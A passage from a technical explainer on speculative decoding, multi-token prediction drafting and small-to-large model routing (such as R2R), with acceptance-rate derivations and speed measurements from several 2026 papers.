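1. The draft model writes $k$ tokens one after another. Its distribution at each position is $q$.
2. The large model reads all $k$ tokens in a single forward pass, which gives its own distribution $p$ at each position and at the one after.
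3. Working from left to right, the program accepts each proposed token $x$ with probability $\min(1,\, p(x)/q(x))$.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to $\max(0,\, p - q)$. If it accepts all $k$ tokens, it draws one more from $p$.

Each round therefore adds between 1 and $k+1$ tokens for one pass through the large model.

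The accept-or-resample rule gives exactly the distribution the large model would have produced alone. Suppose the large model gives "So" 60% and "Thus" 40%, while the draft model gives them 80% and 20%. The program accepts a proposed "So" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, which makes "So" appear 60% of the time. It always accepts a proposed "Thus", which happens 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects "So" and replaces it with "Thus", the only token to which the large model gives more probability than the draft model does. "Thus" therefore appears 40% of the time. In general, if the large model gives a token probability $p$ and the draft model gives it $q$, the token appears with probability $\min(p, q) + \max(0, p - q)$, which equals $p$.

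The acceptance probability at a position is the overlap between the two distributions:

$$a = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$$

The overlap is 0.8 in this example. Overlap measures how much the models agree, not how confident they are. If both models give the same word a 60% probability and the same alternative 40%, the overlap is 1 and the program accepts every proposal, even though the entropy is high enough for a forking token. Confidence helps because two models that are both nearly certain usually favor the same token.

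If $a$ is the same at every position and each acceptance is independent of the others, the expected number of tokens per round is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

With $a = 0.92$ and $k = 5$, this is 4.92.

The speedup is smaller because drafting takes time too. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction $c$ of the time of a large-model pass, the speedup is the expected number of tokens divided by $1 + kc$. With 4.92 expected tokens, the speedup is 3.9 times when $c$ is 0.05 and 2.5 times when $c$ is 0.2. Leviathan and colleagues measured two- to threefold speedups with T5-XXL, an 11B model, on translation and summarizing. Even a lookup table that predicts each token from the one before had an acceptance probability of about 0.2 on translation, which gives a calculated speedup of 1.25 times.

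Speculative decoding increases total arithmetic. With $k = 5$, the large model processes six positions to produce an average of 4.92 tokens, which is 22% more positions than it would process alone, and the draft model adds its own computation.

### A 1.5B model drafting for a 7B one

The best measurement for long reasoning traces comes from *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (Meng, 2026). Meng used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the large model and the 1.5B version from the same family as the draft model, which proposed five tokens per round. Meng ran the pair on all 500 MATH-500 problems, with up to 16,384 tokens per problem.

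Meng varied the temperature on the first 100 problems and found that it made little difference to acceptance. The average acceptance probability was 0.927 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.922 at 0.6 and 0.915 at 0.9. A higher temperature flattens both models' distributions, so their overlap can stay about the same even as each model becomes less certain. At 0.6, each round produced 4.97 tokens, close to what the formula predicts.

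Acceptance didn't fall as the traces grew. Meng compared the two halves of each trace, leaving out the few that ran to about the token limit, and found acceptance 0.010 higher in the second half. Across Meng's tests, 30% to 45% of the rise came from later text containing more numbers and operators. The evidence for the longest traces is limited, since only 11 problems had traces that reached 12,000 tokens. Other researchers have reported steep declines, but Meng points out that they used draft modules trained on texts much shorter than the traces.

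The acceptance probability was at least 93% for numbers and operators, but 79% for words that signal a second look, such as "wait", "however" and "check". These words make up only about 0.85% of the text, so they account for roughly 2% of all rejections. Meng's description of rejections as concentrated on these words is therefore true of the rate but not of the total.

Extra training aimed at uncertain positions didn't help. Meng trained the draft model on the large model's traces with more weight on high-entropy tokens, and it then produced 4.95 tokens per round. It produced 4.96 after the same training with equal weights and 4.99 with no extra training.

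### How much the choice of draft model matters

Meng also replaced the draft model with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is the same size but wasn't trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. With the same large model and problems, the program accepted 2.67 of every five proposed tokens instead of 3.94, and the acceptance probability for words like "wait" fell from 79% to 44%. A token that one small model can predict may therefore be unpredictable to another of the same size.

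Speculative decoding with this draft model was slower than using no draft, at 24 tokens per second compared with 46. A draft model about a fifth the size of the large one takes a lot of time to run, and software overhead probably slowed decoding further, since the formula alone would predict a speedup.

Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, reports a much lower acceptance rate of 0.538, with TinyLlama-1.1B drafting for Llama-2-7B-Chat on code, algebra, grade-school mathematics and chat. The rate was lowest for algebra (0.518) and highest for chat (0.565). At 0.538, drafting five tokens per round would produce an average of only 2.1 tokens per round.

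Differences between the models explain part of the gap between 0.54 and 0.92. TinyLlama shares a vocabulary with Llama 2, but its developers trained it separately, whereas both of Meng's main models learned from the same teacher's traces. Neither of Abdellatif's models is a reasoning model, and their outputs stopped at 64 tokens.

The rest may come from how Abdellatif calculated the average. The draft model proposed a tree of alternatives, with up to three candidates for the first token and two after each of those, and the average weighted every candidate equally. Suppose the draft model splits its probability 99/1 between two tokens and the large model splits it 99.9/0.1. The overlap is 0.991, so sampled proposals would almost always pass. But the likely candidate has an acceptance probability of 1 and the unlikely one 0.1, so the equal-weight average is 0.55. The 0.54 figure is therefore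 not the $a$ in the formula and probably understates how often the models agreed.

The same problem weakens another of Abdellatif's findings, that the large model's entropy correlated only slightly with acceptance (between −0.15 and −0.20). At a very high-confidence position, entropy is low, but a runner-up token may still have a low acceptance probability.

### Drafting from inside the large model

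Many recent models can use multi-token prediction (MTP) instead of a separate draft model. A small add-on module uses the large model's internal state to propose the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in the usual way.

In *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team measured how often proposed tokens are accepted. With three proposals per round, Qwen3.7-Max accepted 87.6% on mathematics, 73.2% on general conversation and 94.6% on agent tasks, which include many fixed formats for calling tools. The smaller Qwen3.6-35A3B accepted 78.3% on mathematics.

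The team also studied how acceptance depends on the large model's confidence. If the module always proposes its most probable token, the acceptance probability is the large model's probability for that token, so it can't be high where the large model is uncertain. If the module samples its proposals, acceptance depends instead on the overlap between the two models' probability distributions. In practice, acceptance still fell roughly linearly as average entropy rose, because small mismatches added up over many plausible tokens. Training the module directly to maximize the overlap cut this dependence on entropy by more than 95%. A well-matched module can thus draft uncertain text nearly as well as confident text, at least within the range of entropy covered in training.

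The table gives current speeds from *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think* (Zeng and Zanette, 2026) for a mix of tasks at temperature 1 with one request at a time. EAGLE-4 is another type of add-on module.

| Large model | Source of drafts | Alone (tokens per second) | With drafts | With drafts and DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | MTP | 136 | 300 | 320 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | MTP | 223 | 466 | 517 |
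| MiMo-7B | MTP | 172 | 364 | 382 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | EAGLE-4 | 127 | 405 | 452 |

DICE, the method Zeng and Zanette propose, draws the random numbers for sampling before drafting starts. The module can then concentrate on the tokens those numbers favor, without changing the large model's output distribution.

The speedup is smaller than the number of tokens produced per cycle of drafting and checking. In Sah's tests on reasoning problems, each cycle produced a median of 2.58 tokens, including the one the large model always contributes, but throughput rose by a factor of only 2.11. Each cycle took about 20% longer than an ordinary step. Dividing 2.58 by 1.2 gives 2.15, so the extra time explains nearly all of the difference.

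The extra arithmetic matters more on a busy server, because tokens that fail the check take up capacity that could serve other users. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeepSeek module that estimates the chance that each proposed token will be accepted, so the server can check fewer of the doubtful ones when it is busy. On live traffic for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each user received text 60% to 85% faster than with the previous one-token MTP module, at the same total output. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) includes the same system, which drafts five tokens in a single pass.

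### Letting the small model's choices stand

Speculative decoding rejects a token whenever the random test fails, even if the large model's replacement means the same thing. In *R2R*, Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked how many disagreements between a small and a large model matter.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote 7.6 million tokens on mathematics, coding and general questions. At every position, the 1.5B model from the same family predicted the most likely next token from the 32B model's preceding text. Its prediction differed from the 32B model's token at 10.8% of positions, ranging from 6.8% in mathematics to 20.2% on general questions.

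The researchers then tested each difference. They inserted the small model's token, let the 32B model finish the sentence, and used a third model, Qwen2.5-72B, to compare the result with the original sentence. If only the wording had changed, as with "let us" for "let's", the difference was neutral. If the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed, it was divergent. Fewer than half of the differences were divergent, and these made up 4.9% of all tokens and 2.8% of those in mathematics.

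These labels concern single sentences, so a divergent token doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer, and a neutral one could still affect later reasoning. As a check, the researchers took 17 AIME problems that the 32B model had solved and kept the small model's token wherever the two models agreed or the difference was neutral. The combination solved 16 of them.

This procedure runs the large model at every position, so it saves no computation by itself. The researchers used the labels to train a router, a network with 56 million parameters that estimates how likely the small model's next token is to be divergent. The router uses only information from the small model, including the token, the internal state and the 100 highest scores. Entropy helps identify divergent tokens, since the small model's average entropy was 3.8 times higher at those tokens than elsewhere. When the router's estimate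 exceeds a threshold, the 32B model writes that token, and then the small model continues.

| System | Average active parameters (billions) | AIME 2024–25 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | Tokens per second on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B alone | 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 142 |
| 14B alone | 14 | 48 | 38 | 44 | 52 |
| 32B alone | 32 | 57 | 45 | 46 | 31 |
| R2R | 5.6 | 55 | 39 | 44 | 84 |

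R2R came within about one question of the 32B model on AIME but scored 6 points lower on the coding test. On AIME, the router called the large model for 12.4% of tokens, over four times the share of divergent tokens in the mathematics data, because it can't identify divergent tokens exactly. Accuracy depended on ignoring harmless differences, since a router trained to flag every difference scored only 40% despite calling the large model slightly more often.

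The gains in the table need two qualifications. R2R wrote 2.8 times as many tokens per second as the 32B model, but its traces were longer, at 18,400 tokens instead of 15,200, so the time per problem fell by a factor of 2.3. The figure of 5.6 billion parameters includes the large model only for the tokens it writes. Before writing one, the large model has to read everything the small model has written since the last call. It reads that text in parallel, which is fast but still takes computation that the figure leaves out.

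R2R was also faster than two speculative decoding methods, which reached 71 and 73 tokens per second, but this comparison used one request at a time. Serving many users is harder because requests switch between the models at different moments, leaving each model with small, irregular batches. *TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that briefly holds requests until enough of them need the same model. With eight requests at once, it produced 2.76 times as much text as the original R2R code.

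A more recent experiment supports the idea that a small model mostly needs help at a few tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), an 8B reasoning model supplied the next token wherever its predictions differed strongly from those of a 0.6B pretrained model. Replacing about 8% of tokens recovered most of the larger model's reasoning ability. The 8B model has to run at every position to find these differences, so the result is more useful as evidence of which tokens matter than as a way to save computation.

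### Cheap to guess, but still in the text

A high acceptance rate shows that another model could have written the accepted tokens, but it doesn't show that the reasoning could do without them. In the earlier pen problem, a small model could easily propose the "408" in "17 × 24 = 408", and the large model would accept it, but the next line would still use that number.

In speculative decoding, the large model also computes its own internal state for every token it accepts. That state depends only on the text, so apart from rounding errors it is the same as if the large model had written the token itself, and later tokens can use it in the same way. If the large model does useful computation while processing a stock phrase, speculative decoding preserves it, whereas a supertoken removes some of the positions where it could happen.

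In the cups puzzle, the large model couldn't have worked out several lines of the trace in one pass, but it can check them in one pass once the small draft model has written them, because every intermediate order is already in the text. The steps still have to be done one after another, but the small model can do them. If the small model makes a mistake in the second line, the large model will probably reject that line, and the program discards everything after it.

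Routing also keeps the tokens in the text, and the large model eventually reads most of them. But it gives up the guarantee, because R2R never compares the small model's unflagged tokens with the large model's distribution. An error that the router misses stays in the trace, and later steps build on it. Confident errors are a particular risk because the router relies partly on the small model's uncertainty to find errors. The method assumes that the small model's versions of predictable tokens are good enough, not that those tokens are redundant.

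The difference between guessing and omitting also applies to final answers that settle early. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) have a model draft its final response partway through its reasoning, while a parallel copy of the request continues the trace. Once the reasoning is complete, the model checks the draft against the full trace and keeps the opening part that still holds. On coding and other long responses, this reduced total waiting time by up to 24.1%, but it didn't reduce computation. Unlike early stopping, this method keeps late corrections, because the model rejects the draft from the point where it no longer fits the full trace.
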